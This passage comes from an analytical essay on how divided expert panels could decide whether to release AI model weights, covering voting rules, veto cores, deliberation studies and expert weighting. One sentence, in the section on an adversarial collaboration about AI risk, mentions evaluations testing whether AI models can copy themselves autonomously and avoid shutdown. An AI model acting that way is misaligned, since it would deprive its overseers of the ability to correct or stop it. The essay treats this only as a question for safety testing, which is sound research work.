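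Experts may also know less about relevant subjects than their titles suggest. Most of the machine learning researchers in Field's survey were unfamiliar with basic terms from AI safety, and a specialist in pandemics may know little about how volunteer programmers find security flaws. Discussion might help most if members explained their own fields to one another instead of defending their conclusions.

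### Discussion that creates a cycle

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) used computer simulations to test the meta-agreement hypothesis. When the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, rational deliberation tended to create inconsistent group preferences rather than remove them. This happened whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement.

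A variation on the example panel shows how a partial change of mind can do this. Suppose the cyber-defence group had started with the ranking OPEN, HOSTED, VETTED. HOSTED would have beaten OPEN by 75 votes to 25 and VETTED by 60 to 40. The misuse group then argues that screening is better than monitoring. The cyber-defence members accept this but keep their first choice, so their ranking becomes OPEN, VETTED, HOSTED. Their views are now closer to the misuse group's, but the panel has a majority cycle instead of a clear winner.

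An earlier simulation, *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model of preference aggregation* (2007), modelled agents who adjusted their rankings to the majority view among agents with similar rankings. Discussion did not make a consistent result more likely when agents listened only to those with very similar rankings. It did when they listened more widely, especially with many options, partly because the agents converged on fewer rankings.

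Simulated agents follow whatever rules their programmers choose, so neither study shows how often real discussions produce cycles. But both suggest that talking helps only if people are open to views unlike their own. The random groups in a deliberative poll make this openness more likely by mixing people who would otherwise rarely meet. Splitting an expert panel into working groups on misuse, access and cyber defence would make it less likely.

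Rafiee Rad and Roy did find, however, that when participants could express indifference between options, deliberation tended to bring them closer to *single-plateaued* preferences. These are like single-peaked preferences, except that a person may have several neighbouring favourites, and they also allow a consistent group ranking. A panel that lets members rank options as tied could therefore still benefit from discussion, even without meta-agreement.

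### Why agreeing on the dimension may not be enough

Philosophers have questioned whether panels should expect or even want meta-agreement. Ottonelli and Porello (2013), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that it is highly demanding once all its requirements are explicit, and "very inhospitable to pluralism". To reach it, the example panel would have to treat open weights as a question about one thing, such as the developer's control. Members who care about monopoly, pandemics or hospital security could then express those concerns only as reasons for more or less control. An organiser who pressed them to do so might make their rankings easier to combine by discarding what the experts know.

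The third step of the process can fail even if the first two succeed. In *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences*, Roy and Abou Zeid (2023) doubt that people who have reached meta-agreement must form single-peaked preferences to be rational. One of their arguments concerns goods that are worth less together than separately. Someone might want a strong coffee or a sleeping pill, but not both. If the options are ordered as coffee alone, both, then the pill alone, this person reasonably ranks the middle one last.

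The cyber-defence group could justify its ranking in the same way. HOSTED combines broad access with filters, so attackers can open accounts while the filters block defenders. A member could agree that HOSTED lies between OPEN and VETTED on control and still consider it the worst of the three. Further discussion of control would not change this ranking, though better exemptions from the filters might.

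A group can avoid cycles without fitting a single order. List mentions a weaker condition that the economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1966. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The example panel fails this test because each option is some group's first choice, another's second and another's last. But if the cyber-defence group decided that VETTED was slightly better than OPEN and still ranked HOSTED last, nobody would rank OPEN first, and VETTED would win with 65 first choices. *S* would still be 0.75. An organiser could therefore ask whether everyone can agree that a certain option is not the best, which may be easier than agreeing on what the dispute is about.

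### Persuasion that backfires

Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023), in *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, found a different problem with deliberating before voting. They propose that people who persuade others should not all end up worse off than if nobody had deliberated. Otherwise, members would have a reason to withhold their arguments.

Common voting rules can violate this condition. Suppose the example panel uses the instant-runoff rule, as Oakland did. Without discussion, OPEN goes out first with 25 votes. These pass to VETTED, which beats HOSTED by 65 to 35. That is the cyber-defence group's second choice. Now suppose the group argues so well that ten misuse experts adopt its ranking of OPEN, VETTED, HOSTED:

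| | OPEN | HOSTED | VETTED | Eliminated | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 25 | 35 | 40 | OPEN | VETTED 65, HOSTED 35 |
| After ten change their minds | 35 | 35 | 30 | VETTED | HOSTED 65, OPEN 35 |

VETTED is now eliminated first, and its remaining supporters prefer HOSTED to OPEN, so HOSTED wins. Gaining ten converts has left the cyber-defence group with the option it wanted least. It would have needed to convert at least 26 of the 40 misuse experts to win outright.

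Adachi and colleagues proved that no voting rule can always prevent this while meeting two other conditions. First, the group must not choose an option if everyone prefers a particular alternative. Second, no single member can always secure one of their own top two options, however the others vote. The condition on persuasion is weaker than a ban on strategic voting, so a rule that fails it also gives some members a reason to misreport their views.

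Each way of avoiding this problem has a drawback. The panel could promise only to choose an option that everyone ranks first, if there is one, but it might then recommend something that all its members consider worse than another option on the list. It could instead accept one unusually powerful member, who would always get their first or second choice. The theorem does not show how often persuasion backfires in practice, because Adachi and colleagues consider only what rules can guarantee. An organiser can check whether persuasion has backfired by collecting rankings before and after the discussion and applying the chosen rule to both sets.

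### Pressure inside the group

Critics of discussion often worry that group members' opinions may become more alike, drift towards extremes or shift towards those of the most privileged members. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for these effects in 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants. They compared opinions before and after discussion in 372 small groups, across 2,601 group-issue pairs.

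They found very little of any of these three effects. The spread of opinion narrowed in 59.5% of cases, but the standard deviation fell by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases, so they more often became more moderate. They moved towards the initial views of men, or of better-educated or richer members, slightly less than half the time. The effects were small even though the average participant's answers moved by about a fifth of the scale.

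Luskin and colleagues credit the design of the polls for much of this. Deliberative polls ask for no joint decision, discourage votes and shows of hands during discussion, and assign people to groups at random. A release panel that must agree on a recommendation lacks the first of these protections and can easily lose the others. The study also did not test deference to seniority or scientific fame, which may be a bigger problem among experts than deference to income. An organiser can keep some of the protection by letting members discuss the evidence together but submit their rankings privately, and by counting the rankings only after discussion ends.

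Even without pressure, discussion can make members less independent. List argues that on questions with a correct answer, talking may make each person more reliable but also make their mistakes more alike. Suppose 11 experts each have a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a safeguard works. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If discussion raises each expert's chance to 70% but leads them all to the same conclusion, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. With three experts, the same discussion would help, because an independent majority would be right only 65% of the time. This is a good reason to record individual estimates before anyone talks, as a Delphi study does.

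### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The test most similar to a release panel was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The participants strongly disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023.

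The 22 participants formed two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and two specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, whom the organisers found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

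| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

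The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute even this change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle.

Participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would take such a demonstration seriously, although theoretical arguments had not convinced them. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Yet one of the strongest cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap,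 or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of opponents.

For logical reasons, a single question rarely settles a large dispute. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and would raise it to 10% if a certain test showed danger. If the sceptic thinks the test has a 2% chance of showing danger, a reassuring result would lower the estimate only to about 0.8%. The sceptic therefore expects the test to leave the estimate almost unchanged. If the sceptic had thought a worrying result likely, the original estimate would already have been higher.

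The two groups' best cruxes were also mostly different. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A release panel could have the same difficulty. Proof that a model cannot help make a virus might reassure the misuse group but not change the views of the equal-access group, because its members were never worried about viruses.

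The institute traces much of the remaining disagreement to general views of the world. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader who commented on the summary suggested instead that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on such arguments, whatever kind of evidence they prefer.

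These results probably make experts look more stubborn than a typical panel would be. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and asked them about an event most will not live to see. A release panel faces more questions that events or tests can settle within months, such as whether a rival will publish an equivalent model. However, few panels could give their members eight weeks for discussion.

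*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger project, a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

Scientists who design studies together with their opponents seem to do somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Few abandoned their original theory, but some learned when their own explanation held and when their opponent's did. New data may have helped more than argument. This suggests that a release panel should have opponents design a test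 of the model together, and agree beforehand what each result would mean, rather than debate for another day.

### What a public sample could add

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll of Americans on AI regulation. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not take part. Participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, not the release of model weights. That law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in hiring, healthcare and housing, rather than generative AI. A developer therefore cannot use the results to learn whether the public would prefer OPEN, HOSTED or VETTED.

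A similar poll could still help a divided panel weigh the risk of attacks against the risk of monopolies. Members of the public can't judge how well a model finds software flaws, but they would suffer from both harms. Organisers could give a random sample of people the panel's agreed facts, let the misuse, equal-access and cyber-defence groups each write part of the briefing, and ask how much extra risk of one kind people would accept to reduce the other. The answers might be as divided as the experts', but they would at least come from people who were not selected for their opinions on open weights.

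## Should a minority of experts be able to block a release?

In a vote between OPEN and VETTED, 60 members of the example panel can recommend publishing the weights while the other 40 warn that someone might use the model to start a pandemic. Under majority rule, that warning counts as 40 votes, however serious it is. The panel could instead let a minority, or even a single member, veto an option.

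### What a veto protects and what it costs

A minority veto makes sense if wrongly releasing the weights is much worse than wrongly blocking their release. Nobody can take the weights back once they are published, but a mistaken veto may only cause a delay.

It may also be that only a few panel members have the relevant knowledge. Suppose five members of a 100-person panel are virologists who have watched the model solve a laboratory problem that usually takes years of training to solve, and the other 95 can't judge how much this matters. Five votes rarely change a majority and five estimates barely move a median, so the panel could easily overlook the only people who understand the danger.

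However, withholding a model also does harm. Vetoes favour the status quo, because a developer whose panel has blocked every proposal will usually carry on as before. Every group can also name a catastrophe. The misuse group fears a pandemic, the equal-access group fears a permanent monopoly over AI, and the cyber-defence group fears an attack on hospitals whose defenders can't get past the filters. If each group could veto its last choice, the panel would reject all three options.

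Individual vetoes become harder to defend as the panel grows. If each of 100 members has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to a good release, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will object. If blocking a release takes five objectors, the chance of wrongly blocking a good one falls to 0.3%, and the five virologists can still stop a dangerous one. This protection is weaker if members tend to make the same mistakes.

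### The unilateralist's curse

A well-known argument for seeking wide agreement starts from the opposite situation, in which anyone can act alone. Suppose several actors, who all want what is best for everyone, independently judge whether to take a step that would affect everyone. If the step is harmful, the actor who most overestimates its value may still take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

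In their model, each actor's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus an independent random error, and an actor takes the step if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of mistaking the harmful step for a good one. With five actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%.

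When several AI developers have similar models, a release by any one of them makes such a model public, even if the others keep their weights private. A veto on one developer's panel can't stop the other developers from publishing.

Giving every expert a veto creates the same problem in reverse, so the curse does not show that publication should require everyone's consent. If any member can block a beneficial step, the member who most underestimates its value decides. Bostrom and colleagues consider the two cases formally equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed", and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. The table shows how often a panel of five would wrongly release or wrongly block a model if each expert had a 16% chance of misjudging a release in either direction and their errors were independent.

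| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one expert can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Any two experts can block | 0.3% | 18% |
| Any one expert can block | 0.01% | 58% |

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common. Letting any two experts block a release is better than a majority vote if publishing a harmful model is more than about five times as bad as withholding a beneficial one. Letting any one expert block is best only if it is about 150 times as bad. Someone thinking of a pandemic may accept a ratio of 150, while someone thinking of a permanent monopoly may consider the two mistakes equally bad. Members who disagree about the release are therefore likely to disagree about the veto too.

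Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a majority vote among everyone able to take the step, but they don't ask for unanimity. They also suggest that actors allow for the curse in their own decisions. An actor's decision to go ahead settles the matter only if all the others have decided against it, which is evidence that the actor is too optimistic. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes that by the same reasoning, people with a veto should raise their estimate of the benefits. This applies less to the virologists, whose objection rests on something the others don't know. The virologists should share what they know before they block a release, although explaining how a model helps to make a virus could itself be dangerous.

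Others deny that acting alone is usually a problem. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on a point that Bostrom and colleagues concede, that history does not clearly support their advice. For instance, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than their failures. They add that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse could have done some good by offsetting their caution.

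Armstrong's answer is more useful to a release panel. Society often catches mistakes at a later stage, so a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for further testing. The unilateralist's curse matters most when there is no later stage. Armstrong gives future AI as an example, and the same is true when a developer publishes model weights.

These arguments support letting a small group of members delay a release, but not letting one member stop it for good. Bostrom and colleagues describe a precedent from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. A release panel could similarly let five objectors delay a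 release by a few months, as long as they name the test that would satisfy them.

### Approval thresholds

A panel can also ask which options are acceptable instead of which one is best. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a group should decide this. Each member ranks the options and says which ones they would accept. The group may then accept several options, one or none, and somebody else chooses among those it accepts. A developer could treat the accepted options as the only ones it may choose from.

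Dong and colleagues say an option may be excluded because too few people accept it, because it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or because a clearly better option is available.

The first reason leads to an approval threshold. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option independently, treat all members alike, treat equally liked options alike, and never drop an option because one more person approves of it. The theorem does not determine how high the threshold should be.

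Suppose every member of the example panel approves of their top two options. HOSTED then has 75 approvals, VETTED 65 and OPEN 60.

| Threshold | Options that pass |
|---|---|
| 60% | HOSTED, VETTED, OPEN |
| 65% | HOSTED, VETTED |
| 70% | HOSTED |
| 80% | None |

Medical panels use thresholds in this range but have no fixed standard. *A modified Delphi method toward multidisciplinary consensus on functional convalescence recommendations*, a study of recovery after surgery, required 75% agreement on yes-or-no items and more than 66.7% on items with three or more grades. HOSTED would meet both standards, but it would fail if the organiser required more than 75% instead of at least 75%.

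A high threshold makes the developer's default important, because the default applies when no option passes. With a threshold of 70%, six misuse experts can bring HOSTED down to 69 approvals by falsely calling it unacceptable. If the default is to serve only screened organisations, those six get their first choice. Dong and colleagues assume that everyone answers honestly, and leave open how well their rules would resist such tactics.

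### Vetoes in proportion to a group's size

A threshold counts only approvals, so it can't distinguish 25 experts with scattered objections from 25 who share the same strong objection. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), the economist Dennis Mueller proposed voting by veto in 1978 to protect individuals from unfair treatment. Moulin extended the method to groups in 1981, letting each group veto a share of the options in proportion to its size, with at least one option always remaining.

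Moulin's rule uses only rankings, so a group can help to block an option that its members would accept. Dong and colleagues correct this with the *Disapproval Veto Core*, the set of options that no group blocks under a stricter test. A group blocks an option if two things are true:

- Every member of the group disapproves of the option.
- The group's share of the panel, plus the share of the options that all its members prefer to this one, is more than 100%.

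With three options, each member prefers two-thirds of them to their last choice, so a group needs more than a third of the panel to block its last choice. The misuse group has 40% of the panel and blocks OPEN. The equal-access group has 35% and blocks VETTED. The cyber-defence group has only 25%, so it can't block HOSTED, which is the only option left.

This rule can let through an option that most members reject. Suppose the misuse group approves only of VETTED. HOSTED then has 35 approvals but is still the only option to survive. The misuse and cyber-defence groups, which make up 65% of the panel, both disapprove of HOSTED. But the only option both groups prefer to it is VETTED, which is a third of the list. Their total is therefore 65% plus 33.3%, or 98.3%, which is too low to block HOSTED.

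Dong and colleagues therefore propose the *Approval-Weighted Veto Core*, which compares a group's size with the number of panel members who approve of the option, not with the size of the whole panel. An option can survive only if at least half the panel approves of it. Small groups gain little power, but a group close to half the panel can block almost anything it dislikes.

If members of the example panel each approve of their top two options, HOSTED narrowly avoids being blocked. Its 25 opponents are exactly a third of its 75 supporters, and blocking it takes more than a third. If a cyber-defence expert replaced one of the misuse experts, there would be 26 opponents and 74 supporters. The opponents could then block HOSTED, which would leave the panel with no acceptable option.

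The third reason for exclusion requires comparing options. Dong and colleagues count a member in favour of one option over another if the member approves of the first and disapproves of the second. Members who disapprove of both count for the one they prefer, and members who approve of both don't count. By this test, HOSTED beats VETTED by 35 to 25 and OPEN by 40 to 25, so there is no longer a majority cycle. The cycle disappears because the misuse group, which prefers VETTED to HOSTED, approves of both, so it isn't counted between them.

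### Who decides how many options there are

Proportional vetoes also depend on how the organiser divides up the options. Suppose the organiser splits OPEN into immediate and delayed publication, and VETTED into a short and a long list of approved organisations. With five options, any group with more than 20% of the panel can block its last choice under the Disapproval Veto Core. The cyber-defence group still ranks HOSTED last and can now block it, although HOSTED won before the split. The misuse group blocks immediate publication but is slightly too small to also block delayed publication. The equal-access group blocks the short list but not the long one. Only delayed publication and the long list survive.

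The options can also carry different weights. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) describes a family of rules in which a group blocks an option if its share of the panel plus the weight of the options it prefers is more than 100%. Moulin's rule gives every option the same weight, and researchers have applied it to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. A newer version weights each option by its share of first choices. VETTED then has a weight of 40%, so the 65 members who prefer it to HOSTED can block HOSTED. The equal-access group can no longer block VETTED, because its 35% share and the 60% weight of the options it prefers add up to only 95%. VETTED becomes the only option that no group can block. Rossi describes the choice of weights as a trade-off between giving majorities power and protecting minorities.

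### Tests on five sets of data

Dong and colleagues compared their rules on five data sets. In the first, CoVal, people ranked four AI-written answers to ethical questions and could mark some as unacceptable. The second came from surveys on political elections. The third used 301 people's priorities for allocating donated kidneys. The fourth was based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom self-driving cars should spare in an accident. The fifth contained 600 simulated votes.

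| Data | Cases | Disapproval Veto Core accepts an option that fewer than half approve | Majority threshold accepts an option that a minority could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Elections | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidneys | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The last column uses the Disapproval Veto Core to decide what a minority could block. By the same measure, the majority threshold failed to protect a minority in 115 of the 600 simulated votes. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core made neither mistake in any data set, as its definition guarantees, and accepted about as many options as the majority threshold. But when everyone approved of at least one option, it often accepted other options if used on its own. Adding the third test prevents this.

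The experiments show that these conflicts arise often, and that protecting minorities only slightly reduces the number of options accepted. They don't show that veto rules lead to better decisions, since no data set records what happened afterwards. Some cases are also artificial. For the kidney data, a computer generated 100 imaginary patients for each case and worked out from people's stated priorities whom they would approve. Nobody has tested any of these rules on an expert panel deciding whether to release a model, where members would have strong reasons to misreport what they find acceptable.

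### Who sits on the panel

The next table assumes that each group keeps its ranking and approves of its top two options, and changes only the number of seats.

| Misuse | Equal access | Cyber defence | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 25 | HOSTED | HOSTED |
| 40 | 25 | 35 | VETTED | VETTED |
| 25 | 40 | 35 | OPEN | OPEN |
| 33 | 33 | 33 | All three | None |
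| 25 | 25 | 50 | OPEN, VETTED | OPEN, VETTED |

In the first three rows, the surviving option is the last choice of the smallest group. An organiser who knows roughly what each kind of specialist thinks can therefore choose the result by deciding which group to make the smallest.

Giving every specialism the same number of seats doesn't solve the problem. On a panel of 99 with three equal groups, one veto rule accepts every option and the other accepts none. The organiser also has to decide what counts as a specialism. In the last row, hospital security and open-source software count as two specialisms with 25 seats each, although their experts rank the options identically. The organiser could just as easily have split the misuse group into biology and cyberattacks, and then OPEN would have been the only option blocked.

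Bostrom and colleagues discuss giving a vote to everyone who could take the step being considered. Those people are often easy to identify, but this rule would leave out anyone who had given up the ability because they thought the step was harmful. A panel of developers with powerful models would leave out any company that had decided not to build one, as well as the hospitals and small firms that would bear much of the harm from an attack. Bostrom and colleagues also mention giving a vote to everyone affected, or to everyone competent to judge, but don't settle who should vote.

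Medical panels face similar choices. The Delphi study on recovery after surgery had seven surgeons, three occupational physicians and three general practitioners. If all 13 answered a yes-or-no item, ten had to agree to reach 75%. The surgeons could therefore always prevent consensus by themselves, but the general practitioners never could. Another Delphi study, *Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care*, cites evidence that a panel's composition can influence its ratings. It adds that people may accept a mixed panel's conclusions more readily, but that mixed panels can find it harder to reach consensus.

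### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

An organiser could weight each expert's judgment by performance rather than reputation. Roger Cooke, who developed the best-known method of testing experts while at Delft University of Technology, wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

In Cooke's method, experts first answer test questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows and they don't. A release panel might estimate how many days hospitals took to install a particular security update. For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high figures, and should think the correct answer has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, 50% below the middle and 95% below the high. Out of 20 correct answers, about one should fall below the low figure, nine between the low and the middle, nine between the middle and the high,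 and one above the high.

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose 20 answers fall into the four ranges as 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62, while one whose ranges are far too narrow, with five answers in each, scores about 0.0001. The organiser multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

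*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. The researchers set weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the weighted panels on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, mainly because the weighted forecasts were more precise. On accuracy alone, equal weighting did slightly better.

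They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy was in the top 5% of shuffled results in 20 studies, whereas two or three would be expected by luck alone.

Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges. Averaging their middle estimates typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as using the best performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, while combining their ranges with either performance or equal weights gave a figure close to the true answer, 200. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that adding experts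 or making the panel more diverse makes combined single estimates worse, but helps when the experts give probabilities. A panel that deliberately mixes specialisms should therefore ask for ranges, even if it doesn't test its experts.

The weights given to individual experts are less reliable. In a study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using different selections of 13 of the 16 test questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight under some selections and all of it under others. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection by the psychologists Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

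Related test questions are another problem, because one surprise can make an expert wrong about several of them at once. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined three studies in which 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

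Questions about AI are especially likely to be related. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, participants forecast AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI progressed faster than most of them expected on all four. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Cooke's method would treat the four misses as separate mistakes, although they may all come from underestimating the pace of AI progress.

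The tournament also suggests that accuracy on short-term questions can't settle disputes about catastrophes. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by the time of the analysis. Participants' accuracy on those was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would not have favoured either side.

A release panel could still use tested weights for estimates that resemble the test questions, such as how long hospitals take to repair their software. It should not use them for rankings of OPEN, HOSTED and VETTED, because those also depend on values, and being good at estimating repair times doesn't entitle anyone to a larger say about monopoly. Weighting the rankings would also let whoever picks the test questions influence the result. If the questions were mostly about software flaws and each cyber-defence expert got double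 weight, that group would have 40% of the total and could block HOSTED under the Disapproval Veto Core. The other two groups would each fall below a third, so OPEN and VETTED would survive.

An organiser can check how much the verdict depends on the choice of members. In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) took a panel of nine doctors who had rated reasons for operating on a swollen artery, divided it into two smaller panels after the fact, and compared the ratings. A release panel can recount its rankings with different numbers of each kind of specialist. If the example panel had two fewer equal-access experts and two more from cyber defence, VETTED would survive the Disapproval Veto Core alongside HOSTED.

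## How have divided expert bodies worded their advice?

After a panel has counted its members' rankings, the wording of its advice affects how much of the disagreement a minister or company board will see. Some bodies publish only what every member will sign. Others report a vote with the minority's reasons, describe the range of opinion without recommending anything, or make their advice depend on future evidence. Readers need to know how many members held each view, which of their disputes are about facts, what evidence would change the advice, and who made the value judgment.

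### The agreed text from Bellagio

In late April 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, brought together experts with a wide range of views on open models for several days of structured discussion at the Bellagio Center in Italy. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) contains the text the participants signed. The 18 signatories included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face, several academics, and Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security. They spoke only for themselves, and the text did not commit them or their employers to anything.

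They agreed on seven points:

1. Open and closed models both have legitimate roles, but a few models, mostly future ones, may be risky enough to need a more restricted release.
2. Openness is a matter of degree and involves more than weights.
3. Publishing weights tends to increase both the good and the harm a model can do.
4. Release decisions should depend on marginal risks and marginal benefits.
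5. There was no compelling evidence that any major AI company had published a model that it clearly shouldn't have.
6. Release decisions depend on how much risk and uncertainty the decision-maker will accept. These are value judgments, and whoever makes them should explain them openly.
7. Open models are not the same as open-source software.

All three groups on the example panel could sign this list and still disagree about OPEN, HOSTED and VETTED. The signatories accepted that some models call for "precautionary friction", such as a staged release. They said the real debate was about where to draw the line in specific cases, but did not say where they would draw it.

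Bateman and colleagues listed 17 open questions. Some are largely factual, such as how often monitoring closed models prevents misuse in practice. Others are partly about values, such as how companies and governments should share responsibility. They describe both sides of several disputes. For example, some people hope better tests will show how close a model is to a danger zone, while others expect continued disagreement about where that zone is. But they do not report how many signatories took each side.

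Two years later, some of the agreement looks dated. The signatories had called their fifth point tentative, and after the dispute over GLM-5.3, an equally mixed group would probably struggle to agree on it. The idea that openness is a matter of degree has lasted better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their data and code. In *Openness as Antidote*, Columbia's Institute of Global Politics also wants more precise terms than "open" and "closed".

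Most of the 17 questions are still open. One was how well companies' own risk thresholds work. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish such thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such efforts are still voluntary. Another question was how to find more ways to reduce risk. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as adding defences afterwards, although it may also remove useful abilities. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concluded in August 2026 that it was unclear how effective safeguards would be, and that companies had little incentive to develop them.

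The signatories also asked which parts of AI governance should be international. A later agreed text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), partly answers this question by calling managing the risks of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest", because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

No official had asked for the Bellagio text, so nobody in government had to accept or reject it.

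### Twelve votes to six on bird flu

In 2011, two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish the papers. Publishing the methods, like releasing a model's weights, could not be undone.

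The board was advisory and had no legal authority over the journals, as Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Its members included Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist, and Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge. Both were among the 22 members who signed *Adaptations of avian flu virus are a cause for concern* (Berns, Casadevall and colleagues), which explained the board's first recommendation.

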